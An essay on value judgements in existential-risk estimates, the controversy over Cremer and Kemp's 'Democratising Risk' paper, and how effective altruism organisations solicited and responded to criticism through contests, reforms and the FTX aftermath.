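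Jeffrey's method also prevents people from counting the stakes twice. Suppose a scientist thinks a hazard has a 0.05% chance of being real but reports 0.2% to be on the safe side. A government that considers a missed hazard 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm should act only if the probability is above about 0.1%. Given the inflated figure, it will act on a hazard that it should have ignored by its own values. A scientist who cares about catastrophe should therefore make the stakes clear and report the probability without inflating it.

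Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability accepts the hypothesis that the probability is correct, and has to decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he admitted that this was one of the most serious objections to his view.

The objection matters much more for existential risk than for the vaccine. If tests show that the chance of contamination is between 0.01% and 0.02%, a doctor would probably make the same choice at either figure. Estimates of existential risk vary far more. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, describes a survey that asked AI experts for the chance of human extinction within five years. Their answers ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Almost any threshold a government might set for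 acting falls within that range, so whoever chooses which experts to believe in effect decides whether the government acts.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives one reason for the disagreement. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, but nobody has records of similar AI catastrophes. Governments still have to act on some estimate. Price points out that *Challenger*'s engineers also had to advise for or against a launch without large trials.

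Beard and colleagues explain that when evidence is scarce, a forecaster's starting belief matters far more than it does in most sciences. One forecaster might put the probability that a danger is real at 1 in 10, and another at 1 in 10,000. Both then see evidence that is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The pessimist's odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%, while the optimist's go from 1:9,999 to 3:9,999, or about 0.03%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but their estimates remain on opposite sides of a 0.1% threshold.

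This makes the estimates subjective but doesn't turn them into moral judgements, because someone can start out pessimistic about AI without holding any view about future generations. Cremer and Kemp often mention subjectivity and hidden values together, although the two problems need different remedies. Averaging several people's forecasts reduces the effect of one person's temperament, but not of a moral assumption they all share.

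When evidence is scarce, other motives can more easily shape an estimate. According to Beard and colleagues, Martin Hellman openly selected the evidence for his estimate of the chance of nuclear war to avoid seeming "alarmist". Concern for one's reputation is also a value, and here it probably lowered the estimate.

### Claims too modest to be wrong

The philosopher Gregor Betz has offered another defence of the value-free ideal. He argues that scientists who lack the evidence for a definite answer, or even for a probability, can weaken their claim until it is as secure as the statement that coal burns. If slides of rat livers are ambiguous, they can report the range of possible tumour rates. If they can't predict a policy's effects, they can list the outcomes they can't rule out. Betz's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's guidance to its authors, under which they match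 the form of a statement to what is known, from admitting ignorance to giving a full probability distribution.

Stephen John's reply, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, argues that the IPCC has not escaped inductive risk because it still has to "translate" its claims. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), likewise thinks that scientific advisers have to make value judgements for practical reasons, whether or not scientists in general do. For example, the IPCC uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%. A scientist whose own estimate is between 60% and 70% has to decide whether to use the word, and might reasonably ask which mistake would do more harm. Betz would presumably tell her to report the range, which works if her readers have the time and training to use it.

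Hedging works well for some questions about catastrophe but badly for the overall chance of extinction. People with any moral outlook can use a claim like "If a nuclear war put this much smoke into the upper atmosphere, harvests would fall by between these two amounts." But "AI could possibly cause human extinction this century" is true whether the chance is 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 billion, so a government could not use it to decide anything.

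Most specialists now reject the value-free ideal, though Brown, a philosopher who also rejects it, notes that the consensus is not complete. Stamenkovic (2024) describes a clear shift in the philosophy of science towards giving values more influence at every stage of research. Jacob Stegenga, one of the ideal's remaining defenders, argues in *Bias in science can and must be exposed* that scientists should always try to keep values out, because scientific methods can gradually strip away their prejudices. That is a reasonable hope in medicine, where new trials keep correcting old mistakes, but researchers who study extinction can't expect the same correction.

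### What is in Ord's one in six

Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century depends on several kinds of judgement, only some of them moral. The moral judgements are mainly in his definition of existential catastrophe, which includes some outcomes that leave survivors. Journalists overlook this when they report his figure as the chance of extinction. If half of the estimated risk came from catastrophes with survivors, the chance of extinction would be one in twelve.

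The figure also depends on what Ord assumes people will do. He allowed for the possibility that humanity will start to take these dangers seriously, and said his estimates would otherwise have been substantially higher. Beard and colleagues generally treat published estimates as forecasts that assume people will keep making about the same effort to reduce the risks. Someone who reads Ord's figure that way will overestimate how optimistic he is about present policies.

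More than half of Ord's total comes from AI, which he puts at one in ten. He started from roughly a one in two chance that AI will outperform people at almost every task within the century, so his estimate implies about a one in five chance of catastrophe if it does. Cremer and Kemp object that he relied on a survey of machine-learning researchers, because they consider the survey's methods questionable. Splitting the estimate lets critics correct one part of it. Someone who now thinks such AI is almost certain to arrive this century and accepts the one in five chance of catastrophe would roughly double Ord's figure for AI without reconsidering any moral question.

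Ord presented his figures as rough orders of magnitude that could easily be three times too high or too low. His estimate of one in six could then be anything from one in eighteen to one in two. That whole range is far above 0.1%, and so is the superforecasters' 1% estimate of human extinction by 2100. People with quite different values could therefore agree that the danger is not negligible. Moral weights would matter much more if a hazard's estimated probability were one in a million.

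*Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) recommends adding a measure of confidence to such estimates. Readers would be less likely to mistake "one in six, with low confidence" for a measurement.

### Whose values should guide the choices that remain?

Researchers could use their own values and disclose them. Rudner, Douglas, and Cremer and Kemp all want scientists to make their value judgements explicit, and Douglas adds that this would make it easier to see why experts disagree. But disclosure usually gives readers a reason to distrust a result without giving them a way to correct it. A minister who learns that a report's author is a strong longtermist can't work out what the author would have concluded without that view. Researchers may also fail to disclose assumptions they haven't noticed.

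Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, suggests a more useful kind of disclosure, in which scientists state social values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and offer several policy packages that serve different goals. Someone still has to choose which packages to offer, and that person has much the same power as the organisers who set the options for a citizens' assembly.

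Philip Kitcher and Andrew Schroeder would give the public's values more authority. In Kitcher's ideal of "well-ordered science", research serves the priorities that people of all perspectives would support after informed, sympathetic discussion. Schroeder argues that when scientists working on public questions cannot avoid a value judgement, they should normally use the values of the public or its representatives. He excludes values that nobody should act on, such as racist ones.

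A researcher who tried to follow this advice on extinction would have trouble identifying the public's values. The share of people who see extinction as uniquely bad depends so heavily on how the future is described that she could choose whichever answer suited her. She would also have to decide which values to exclude. Racist values are easy to exclude, but it is much less clear whether to exclude a sincere religious belief that the end of the world is not a human responsibility.

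In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), Helen Longino argues instead that objectivity belongs to a community, not to individual scientists, and depends on criticism among them. People with different values need public places to criticise one another, some shared standards, and roughly equal intellectual authority, and they have to change their minds when the criticism is good. Of these proposals, hers is closest to Cremer and Kemp's call for a more varied field. For example, a researcher who doesn't want humanity to settle space is more likely to notice when a colleague's definition assumes that it should.

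Douglas points out that nobody has settled how diverse such a group must be, what expertise its members need, or what counts as agreement. Criticism can also expose an assumption without showing what should replace it. In the existential-risk tournament, for example, the two sides disagreed about AI almost as much after months of argument as they had before.

Longino's approach is best for estimating probabilities, because critics with different hopes can spot where someone's wishes have influenced a number. But it gives researchers no special right to decide how bad a missed hazard is compared with a false alarm. That is a moral judgement about other people's lives, so the public has a better claim to make it, preferably after the kind of discussion a citizens' assembly allows.

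### Separation as a working rule

Cremer and Kemp's separation still works as a rule for organising research, though it doesn't describe a value-free science. Dressel's article *Inductive risk* examines a similarly modest version of the value-free ideal, under which scientists should avoid significant moral and political judgements "as much as possible" when they make scientific choices. A researcher can follow that rule while admitting that some judgements will remain.

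The rule does harm if people treat the ethical half as optional. The historian Charles Weiner, whom Sundaram quotes, thought this happened at the Asilomar conference, where participants treated genetic engineering as a purely technical problem.

AI companies set their own risk thresholds and judge their own safeguards against them. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that a company doing this has decided how much risk is tolerable, a decision that belongs to society.

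Experts reporting on a dangerous virus experiment could apply this separation. Suppose some put the chance that the experiment starts a pandemic at 1 in 1,000 and others at 1 in 100,000. By the formula for inductive risk, the danger is serious on both estimates if missing a pandemic would be more than about 100,000 times as bad as needlessly stopping the experiment, and negligible on both if it would be less than about 1,000 times as bad. The experts could publish those two ratios without choosing between them. A citizens' assembly could then judge how much worse missing a pandemic would be, and would need to know which experts were right only if its answer fell between the two ratios.

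## What was reported about pressure over the paper's publication

Researchers can correct one another's hidden assumptions only if they feel free to publish criticism. In her forum post announcing *Democratising Risk*, Cremer wrote that people in her field, whom she did not name, had tried to stop its publication because they feared it would offend funders. The paper and the replies to her post are public, but almost everything known about the months before publication comes from Cremer.

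### Twenty-eight versions

Cremer had been an insider in effective altruism for years. In 2017, when she was 22, the German magazine Stern used her story to introduce the movement to its readers, according to *The good delusion* (2022). In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), an article for Vox, Cremer wrote that by 2021 she found disagreeing with the movement's core assumptions "rather exhausting". She hoped the paper would give other approaches some breathing space.

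Cremer and Kemp released the 28th version of the paper. More than 20 people had reviewed drafts, and Cremer and Kemp had chosen about half of these reviewers because they expected them to be sceptical. Cremer wrote that many effective altruists judged the paper on its arguments and improved it, while others accused her and Kemp of poor scholarship or bad intentions. In her view, the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism. Her impression is based on about 20 people, and honest disagreement could explain it, since committed effective altruists were also the reviewers most likely to think the paper was wrong.

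Cremer wrote that reviewers who had told her and her co-author that the field already welcomed criticism then tried to prevent the paper's publication. Many of these reviewers were senior scholars, who said in private that criticising central figures in effective altruism could make it impossible to get money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and her co-author lost collaborators and mentors who disagreed with them about whether to publish, whether funders would turn against them and their institutes, and whether the researchers they criticised would be upset. They considered publishing anonymously.

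"Tried to prevent" could mean anything from friendly advice to a threat, and Hudson asked which it was. Another reader took it to mean strong discouragement, because nobody had forced the authors to do anything. That seems the most likely meaning. Cremer and Kemp posted the paper on SSRN, an online repository for research that a journal has not yet accepted, so their opponents had to persuade them or their employers rather than an editor. Cremer, who posts on the forum as CarlaZoeC, recalled being told that the paper would damage an institution. A junior researcher would struggle to treat that as ordinary advice if it came from someone with influence over her next job.

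The hostile reviews were not suppression, since Cremer and Kemp had asked sceptics for their opinions and a reviewer can call a draft weak without suppressing it. But the paper's publication doesn't prove that the pressure was mild because, as one reader pointed out, outsiders don't hear about a paper when pressure succeeds in stopping it.

### Whether anyone really said it

One forum reader, Lukas, doubted that anyone had told the authors not to criticise central figures because it might cost them funding, and thought only a cartoon villain would say that. He reasoned that a reviewer who believed the paper was unfair would say so, and that bringing up money would only make the movement look worse. Another reader, Joey, answered that he had heard such warnings several times from different people in effective altruism.

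Lukas then spoke to Cremer. He reported that private information from her had convinced him that people with a track record in effective altruist or longtermist research had discouraged publication because of concerns about funding. He added that the case arose from a particular combination of circumstances and that not every part of the movement faced the same pressure. His change of mind is the best outside support for her account because he had begun as a sceptic, but it isn't independent, since the information came from Cremer. Joey's experience doesn't rely on her, but it concerns other occasions.

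Someone else suspected that the post was an appeal for sympathy because it devoted far more space to the authors' courage than to the paper. Ben, who had advised Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute for more than a year, replied that her frustration was genuine and that she cared about the health of the field. The suspicious reader largely withdrew the charge. Ben had not reviewed the paper and had no first-hand knowledge of the discussions with reviewers.

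### What funders said in public

William MacAskill replied while on holiday, after skimming the post and the paper. He was sorry that people had discouraged the authors and that they had needed to worry about money. He offered to fund "red team" work, which deliberately looks for faults in the movement's ideas or the practical conclusions people drew from them. He promised to try to consider any suggestions by the end of January.

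Several grantmakers joined him in the thread under Cremer and Kemp's announcement. One, whom the others called Nick, wrote that he would not count such criticism as a "black mark" in any funding decision. Another commenter agreed, writing that whoever had warned the authors "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, another of the movement's grantmaking bodies, was interested in paying for critiques of popular ideas. Adam Gleave said that when he recommended grants, he would count well-argued criticism of orthodox views strongly in an applicant's favour.

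Gleave's condition is reasonable, but it could also cause a sincere promise to fail. Hudson argued that a field is in terrible health if criticising its dominant view costs people funding, but that funders may properly refuse to support *poor* criticism. Others answered that it is hard to separate a judgement about quality from disagreement with the conclusion. A grantmaker who finds most critical papers unconvincing could reject nearly all of them without meaning to punish anyone.

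Cremer took Hudson's comment as an insinuation that she and Kemp deserved to lose their funding. Hudson replied that the point had been abstract and that the paper came nowhere near justifying a loss of funding.

The most detailed argument that the fear was unfounded came from a commenter who had worked for three years at the Centre for Effective Altruism and was about to start a job at Open Philanthropy. He found it "inconceivable" that the Future of Humanity Institute, with dozens of researchers and a steady flow of grants, would lose money over one paper. Kemp's Cambridge centre did not appear in Open Philanthropy's grants database, so there was no grant to withdraw. He had also spent a long time looking for proof that funders punished critics and had found only vague accusations. He expected at least one clear case to have come out if things were as bad as people claimed.

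He disclosed his new job, and his point about the grants is good. But it concerns institutes, and a researcher on a short contract has to think about her own next post. An institute without a grant may also hope to get one. Kemp said in an interview with Jones and Klemperer (2022), published in *Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and democracy*, that he had drifted away from effective altruism but was "more or less forced" back at the end of 2018, partly because the field depended on the movement's money.

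Cremer agreed that the evidence that Open Philanthropy would retaliate was too weak to justify the senior scholars' reaction. She and Kemp had asked them why they expected retaliation and had found their arguments unconvincing. Her own experience of the organisation's staff suggested the opposite. But she worried that people with influence over junior researchers' funding and positions had believed it would retaliate and had acted on that belief. She wrote that Open Philanthropy might be behaving perfectly well while researchers further down the hierarchy did harm by assuming that it wouldn't.

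### A chilling effect without a threat

A chilling effect occurs when fear of the consequences keeps people from saying something they are entitled to say, even if nobody has threatened them. Suppose an institute gets £1 million a year from one funder, and its director thinks there is a 2% chance that a junior colleague's critical paper would cost it the grant. The expected loss is £20,000 a year. The institute gains little from the paper, so the director advises against publishing it. The true chance might be zero, and the funder might never learn that the paper exists.

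The junior researcher can't tell whether the director knows something or is guessing. If she drops the paper, the director never finds out that the funder wouldn't have minded, and gives the next person the same advice. If that person hears the advice from two directors, it sounds more credible, even if both heard it in the same conversation.

Concentrated funding makes this worse. If five funders each provided a fifth of the institute's grants, the same 2% risk from one of them would have an expected cost of £4,000, and the director could ask the other four for help. More funders would not remove the fear if they all took advice from the same few people.

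Public assurances such as Nick's challenge the belief directly and take little effort to give. They would have been more useful before Cremer and Kemp showed anyone a draft. The people who give them may also change jobs, and a junior researcher may still worry about the supervisor who writes her references.

Cremer's experience after publication should have reassured other critics a little. Writing as CarlaZoeC, she later said that effective altruists had so far been kind to her and seemed to care that people heard all the arguments, including those they disagreed with. She hoped her example would encourage others to speak. It may have done so, although others could also see that the paper had gone through 28 versions and that several friendships had ended over it.

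### The early draft with Torres

Another dispute began when a forum reader reported a tweet in which the critic Émile P. Torres said they had co-authored a "penultimate version" of the paper. The reader called it extremely deceptive to leave this out of both the paper and the post, and asked whether Torres's involvement explained why reviewers had reacted badly. A second reader pointed to Cremer's posted answer to a reviewer who asked whether the authors hated longtermism. She had written that both of them were longtermists. The reader thought a full answer would have mentioned a third author who considered longtermism dangerous.

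Cremer gave a different history, in which Torres and Kemp had written a very early draft and invited her to work on it in December 2020. She liked some of the arguments but thought the tone and content needed major rewriting. She wanted to start a discussion within effective altruism, but she thought Torres wanted to warn other people against the movement. Torres had also published large parts of the draft as a short book without consulting the others. In video calls, the three agreed to part ways, remove Torres's sections, and cite the book where the paper drew on it.

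"Penultimate" and "very early" can't both describe the same point in a series of 28 versions, unless Torres meant the last version before the rewriting. Dated drafts would settle the question. Cremer's account fits the finished paper, which cites Torres, and the usual academic practice of listing as authors only the people responsible for the final text.

She also said that the people who pressed her and Kemp not to publish knew nothing about the earlier collaboration. They might have mentioned Torres only as an example of how critics lose opportunities. If that is right, Torres's involvement cannot explain the pressure, but this too depends on her account.

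The complaint about disclosure is stronger against the post than against the paper. Torres's part in an abandoned draft does not affect whether Bostrom's definition is too narrow, but it has some relevance to an account of how reviewers treated the authors, and one sentence of acknowledgement would have let readers judge how much. Cremer openly said that one reason for ending the collaboration was that many effective altruists would have dismissed the arguments if Torres's name had been on them. She may well have been right. If so, the authors had changed how they presented their case because they feared the movement's reaction to Torres's name.

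### How common self-censorship is

One unverified case can show that a problem is possible, but it is very little evidence of how often the problem occurs. Suppose researchers thought of ten critical papers, gave up on nine under pressure, and published one and complained. The public would see one paper and one complaint, just as it would if nobody had thought of the other nine.

Cremer wrote that many effective altruists thanked her privately for "standing in the firing line", and that some agreed with the paper but asked her not to name them. *Doing EA Better*, a long anonymous critique posted in January 2023, predicted that many readers would agree with much of it but would have kept quiet for fear of losing their careers, access to the movement or chance of future grants. In *Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles*, posted the same month, RobertM (2023) described moving to Berkeley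 to work on the discussion site LessWrong and repeatedly hearing that people were afraid to criticise a funder's ideas or question a funder's honesty.

RobertM set out the eight possible outcomes, depending on whether someone publishes a criticism, whether it is accurate and whether the funder then supports their work, and concluded that withholding accurate criticism does harm even after allowing for lost grants. That is plausible for the movement as a whole, but telling people to be brave doesn't change the fact that the movement gets most of the benefit while the critic may lose funding.

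None of this is systematic evidence. RobertM was relying on personal experience and said so. People who have been frightened are more likely to write about it than people who haven't. Both posts also appeared soon after the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, so many people were already talking about funders. Some commenters gave testimony on the other side. One had published several critiques of organisations funded by Open Philanthropy while working at another organisation it funded, and had found that good arguments were enough. Another had heard of much worse in other academic fields.

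Kemp has since made a broader claim that does not depend on fear. He told Jones and Klemperer that billionaires support academics whose ideas match their own interests, and that MacAskill would not have had their backing if he had campaigned for moratoriums on technologies such as facial recognition. Donors who fund people they agree with could make a field uniform without any critic losing a grant. A survey of self-censorship would not detect this, because the potential critics would never have joined the field.

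A useful survey would ask researchers, in confidence, whether they had held back a criticism in the past year, whose reaction they feared, and whether anyone had warned them or they had guessed. It would ask the same questions in a field with many funders, since researchers in every field have some caution about offending powerful colleagues. Funders could also compare the success rates of applicants who had criticised them with those of similar applicants who had not. A lower rate for critics would be worrying, but an equal rate would not rule out a problem, because the most frightened researchers would be among those who had not criticised funders.

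## How effective altruism invites criticism and what it does with it

Between June 2022 and the end of 2023, effective altruism organisations awarded about $540,000 in prizes for work that challenged their ideas. They already had a busy public forum and staff who handled complaints. Many critics accept that the movement asks for criticism unusually often, but doubt that this criticism has much effect on who controls the money.

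### Votes, lists of mistakes and complaints staff

Most criticism appears on the Effective Altruism Forum. Readers vote posts up or down, and posts with higher scores, known as karma, stay prominent for longer. People who have earned more karma cast heavier votes. If a long-standing member's vote counts for six, two such members can cancel out a dozen newcomers. This weighting helps bury spam and abuse, but it also gives more influence to those most invested in the movement. Readers can vote separately on a comment's quality and on whether they agree with it, but a vote on a post may mean either. *Doing EA Better* asked readers to vote on whether it was useful, not on whether they agreed.

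The Forum's moderators enforce civility rules and allow pseudonyms. By early 2023, posts about the community had their own section of the front page, and one user was frustrated that it showed only three at a time. Separating these posts keeps arguments about scandals from crowding out research, but it also makes the arguments easier to miss.

GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the Forum and the movement's main conferences, publish lists of their own mistakes. These lists give critics somewhere to start, although each organisation decides what to include. The centre also employs a community-health team, which advises on conflicts and takes complaints about people's behaviour. Someone afraid to accuse a colleague in public can go to the team in private, but its staff work for one of the organisations they might have to criticise.

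After Cremer's post, MacAskill had offered to fund "red team" work, and others organised such work as training. In the spring of 2022, teams in a Red Team Challenge each chose a popular idea and looked for faults in it. Training for Good's *Red Teaming Topics* suggested, for example, the claim that this could be the most important century in human history. An exercise like this gives people practice in criticism, but nobody is required to respond to the faults they find.

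### The Criticism and Red Teaming Contest

In *Announcing a contest*, Lizka, finm and jtm (2022) invited entries ranging from fact-checking to philosophical critiques and evaluations of whole projects. They received 341 entries by the September deadline and awarded 31 of them a total of $120,000, up from the planned $100,000.

| Prize | Winner | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | Alex Bates, for two entries | GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model, and how to handle uncertainty in such models |
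| $20,000 | Jennifer Lin | An influential forecast of when advanced AI will arrive |
| $20,000 | Lukas Gloor | A new approach to population ethics |
| $5,000 each | Seven second prizes | Subjects included arms races, criminal-justice grants and the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| $1,000 each | Twenty honourable mentions | Subjects included longtermism, climate change, vegan nutrition and hiring |

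Lin's entry shows what the judges valued. She reviewed Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing power advanced AI will need by comparing it with brains and evolution. Cotra used the total computation that evolution performed as an upper limit on the computation needed to find a workable AI by trial and error. Lin objected that nobody knew how to specify a set of designs that was small enough to search and contained a workable one. The judges liked how clearly she objected to a standard reference, but they wanted more help for people who had to make decisions without a settled forecast.

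At least two judges scored each entry, and at least four scored each winner of a top or second prize. The panel rewarded some entries that individual judges disliked, so that one sceptic could not veto a challenge to the movement's foundations. Several judges had ties to the Centre for Effective Altruism, and judges stood aside where they had a conflict of interest. They could not all stand aside for Zvi Mowshowitz's entry, because it criticised the contest itself. The entry also listed 21 assumptions that he thought effective altruists rarely stated. Many judges disagreed with him, but the panel awarded him $1,000.

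Thorstad also won $1,000 for a paper on existential risk and the "time of perils". The judges complained that he had not discussed the reasons for thinking that risk will fall after this century. They gave another $1,000 to a reader for supplying some of those reasons in a comment.

None of the three entries that won top prizes has a documented effect on a particular grant. The judges doubted that Bates's findings should change GiveWell's recommendations. The clearest result came from an entry that won only $1,000. In it, Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant argued that the income gains from treating children for intestinal worms fade over time, whereas GiveWell had assumed they stayed constant. GiveWell expected to lower its estimate of the treatment's cost-effectiveness by 10% to 30%, and roughly calculated that the change would have influenced $2 million to $8 million of funding.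 That is a substantial effect for one critique, though GiveWell did not name a later grant that would change.

### GiveWell's Change Our Mind Contest

The deworming critique helped inspire GiveWell's own contest, which closed at the end of October 2022. GiveWell received 49 entries and gave every one a prize: two of $20,000, eight of $5,000 and 39 of $500. It gave another $20,000 to the institute where the deworming critics worked. One researcher then went through all the entries, picked out 100 separate suggestions, and recorded whether GiveWell would work on each.

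Noah Haber won a first prize for an entry on the "optimizer's curse", the tendency to choose options one has overestimated. Suppose programme A does ten times as much good per dollar as giving people cash, and researchers know this precisely. Programme B really does eight times as much, but a noisy study is equally likely to put it at four or twelve. Half the time B will look better than A, and anyone who trusts the estimates will fund the worse programme. Haber wanted GiveWell to simulate the uncertainty in its estimates and rank programmes by a cautious figure, such as the value each has an 80% chance of exceeding.

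GiveWell replied a year later in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023). It rejected Haber's ranking rule because its researchers already reduce figures they distrust. For example, they apply an 87% cut to one study's estimate of how much deworming raises adult income, and ranking the programme by a cautious figure as well would penalise it twice for the same doubt. But GiveWell agreed to show ranges for its key figures routinely. In its example, the best guess for bed nets in Uganda is 18 times the value of cash, with a range from 7 to 27. GiveWell would still rank programmes by the best guess, so it did not expect large shifts in its grants.

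The other first prize went to Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present, who found weak points in GiveWell's analysis of water chlorination. GiveWell expected their entry to change one programme's estimated cost-effectiveness by roughly 5% to 10%. It thought the contest might move some money between programmes but would probably not change which charities it recommended.

These changes are modest but could easily be worth the cost. *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, points out that even an improvement of a fraction of a per cent matters to an organisation that distributes tens of millions of dollars. Spending $50 million a quarter of one per cent more effectively would do an extra $125,000 worth of good, slightly more than GiveWell paid in prizes.

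Reviewing the results of past grants can reveal problems that outside readers would struggle to find. When GiveWell reviewed a 2022 safe-water grant, it found that the charity's own staff had measured chlorine by matching test results to a colour wheel, which is subjective. All the grants in GiveWell's recent safe-water portfolio include external surveys. This change came from checking what had happened in the field, and it is a clearer change in grant-making than any documented result of the water entry.

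GiveWell deliberately kept its contest narrow. Arjmand, its special projects officer, said it wanted criticism that staff could evaluate fairly easily and that was likely to affect upcoming decisions. This is sensible for a first attempt, but it excludes the question of who should make those decisions.

### Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest

A contest about AI is harder to judge because nobody can yet check most of the answers. Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 for arguments that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023, *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). The contest replaced one that FTX's charitable fund had started before the exchange collapsed.

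The contest drew 135 entries and had six winners. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow shared one of the two $50,000 first prizes for an argument from interest rates. People who expect AI to make them very rich, or to kill them, have less reason to save, so lenders would demand higher interest. Long-term rates had not risen, which suggested that investors did not expect such AI within 30 years. Quintin Pope won the other first prize for arguing that human evolution provides no evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its training in good behaviour. Open Philanthropy considered the Forecasting Research Institute's existential-risk tournament the best recent challenge to its own views on AI, and gave the institute a separate $75,000 for it.

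Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest on AI rewarded disagreement, since the winners were generally less worried about AI than the organisation was. Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, cautioned that the judges did not accept every argument and that other judges might reasonably have chosen differently. When several readers asked what had changed, Schukraft replied that the winning entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". There is no documented case of an entry changing a grant or policy.

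That doesn't make the contest a failure, since a foundation can reasonably keep its position after reading the best arguments against it. But Open Philanthropy did not publish the judges' estimates from before and after they read the entries, so outsiders could not tell careful consideration from indifference.

### Cremer's list of reforms

Cremer wanted to change how the movement makes decisions, which none of the three contests offered to do. After funders said on the Forum that they would pay for criticism, she drew up *EA Structural Reforms*, with comments from Kemp, and circulated it among them. She was confident enough about some measures to want someone hired full-time to implement them:

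- Whistleblowers would get legal, financial and social support.
- Institutions would list their funders on their websites, and grantmakers would report conflicts of interest in detail.
- Within five years, each institution would halve its reliance on the movement's own funders.
- Within five years, groups would make funding decisions collectively.
- Members would vote each year on their biggest worries about the central organisations, which would promise in advance to address the top few.

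She wanted to start collective funding with small pots of money for a low-risk cause. People would weigh the arguments in public and then vote, with a suitable role for subject experts. One possible method was quadratic voting, in which each additional vote for the same option costs more. One vote costs one credit, for example, while three cost nine. Meanwhile, a random sample of effective altruists would review the decisions of an existing grants committee.

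A second list contained ideas she thought needed more research. One was a "counter foundation", with independent staff and its own donations, that would investigate effective altruist and other philanthropic institutions. Its minimum budget would rise with the movement's other grants.

In *How effective altruists ignored risk*, Cremer recalls spending an hour in MacAskill's office in February 2022 arguing for such measures. He told her that the movement's leaders held a wide range of opinions. She says she was "entirely unsuccessful" in getting effective altruists to adopt any of her suggestions. They praised her criticisms and agreed with many, but did little.

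The article also describes a draft scoring system that she says someone leaked to her in 2019. Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism were testing it to rate conference attendees. It deducted points for an IQ below 120, and gave low scores for work on poverty or climate change and high scores for work on AI or for effective altruist organisations. The person responsible told her that the centre had dropped the idea and agreed that the community should know about it, but she says nobody told them. The rejected draft is weak evidence of how the centre treated people, but if her account is right, the failure to disclose it is stronger evidence for her complaint about transparency.

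Cremer blames the movement's relationship with FTX on its habit of relying on well-meaning individuals instead of institutions that can catch their mistakes, not on longtermism or utilitarianism. She proposes more experiments. Local groups could try online deliberation, for example, and Open Philanthropy could fund a research body to collect the results. She believes hundreds of experiments already show that inclusive decision-making works, but the evidence from citizens' assemblies is more mixed. Little of it concerns grants, which is another good reason to begin with small sums.

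### Shallow and deep criticism

*Doing EA Better* borrowed several of Cremer's reforms and suggested why they had not been adopted. It distinguished "shallow" criticism, which proposes small technical adjustments in the movement's own vocabulary, from "deep" criticism, which calls for large changes or challenges prominent people. It argued that the movement welcomed shallow criticism but resisted deep criticism. Other members might dismiss a deep critic as badly informed or insufficiently committed, and the critic could lose grants as a result.

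The contests only partly fit this description. In their entries, Gloor questioned the usual way of thinking about population ethics, and Thorstad challenged a basic argument for existential-risk research. Both criticisms are intellectually deep, but accepting them would not have required anyone to give up control of a budget. The movement seems more comfortable with criticism of its theories than with criticism of its leaders' power, even though criticism of a theory can have wider implications.

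The best candidate for a good deep critique that received too little attention is an entry in the 2022 contest by someone using the name Sven Rone, who warned that the movement had a conflict of interest over the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. Rone pointed out that 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organisation, had covered Bankman-Fried very favourably while its wider community depended on his donations. The entry won no prize, but one judge later recommended it for raising an important risk, while disagreeing with some of its claims.

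### FTX as a test

Rone's warning looked very different after Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022. A court later convicted him of fraud. Despite its focus on unlikely disasters, the movement had not prepared for the loss of one of its main donors. According to *The good delusion*, the exchange's Future Fund had committed more than $130 million in 2022, and the fund's staff resigned during the collapse. The New Republic's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Moral Emptiness of Effective Altruism* notes that Cremer had complained about Bankman-Fried's influence in August 2022.

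Neither Cremer nor Rone predicted Bankman-Fried's fraud, and three of his colleagues testified at his trial that only they and he had known about it. A more democratic grants committee would probably have accepted his money too. Cremer's proposal to halve dependence on the movement's funders would have helped more, because it would have limited the damage from losing a donor for any reason.

The collapse also exposed ordinary weaknesses in management. Effective Ventures, a pair of charities, one British and one American, was the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and about ten other projects. Robinson (2024), in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, reports that neither charity had a chief executive before the collapse. In mid-2022 they had only one in-house lawyer, who had just started and worked on the British side. Part-time board members were supposed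 to oversee everything. Robinson, who became chief executive of the American charity in January 2023, writes that the boards had begun to discuss reforms but had mostly not carried them out.

Effective Ventures commissioned an investigation from the law firm Mintz, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. The firm found no evidence that anyone at the charities knew about the fraud at FTX, according to Robinson's *EV updates* (2023). The charities did not publish the full findings, citing confidentiality and legal privilege. They paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, the full amount they had received from FTX in 2022. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, was satisfied that the trustees had acted quickly to protect the British charity's money and deal with conflicts of interest.

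Critics also wanted to know whether leaders had ignored warnings about Bankman-Fried's character, a separate question from whether they knew of a crime. Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from one of the boards over its handling of FTX, called for an external investigation with public results. Another Forum user repeated the call in July 2024. Confidentiality may have been a good reason to withhold the Mintz findings, but without them the wider movement could learn much less from its mistakes.

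### Three replies to the structural critics

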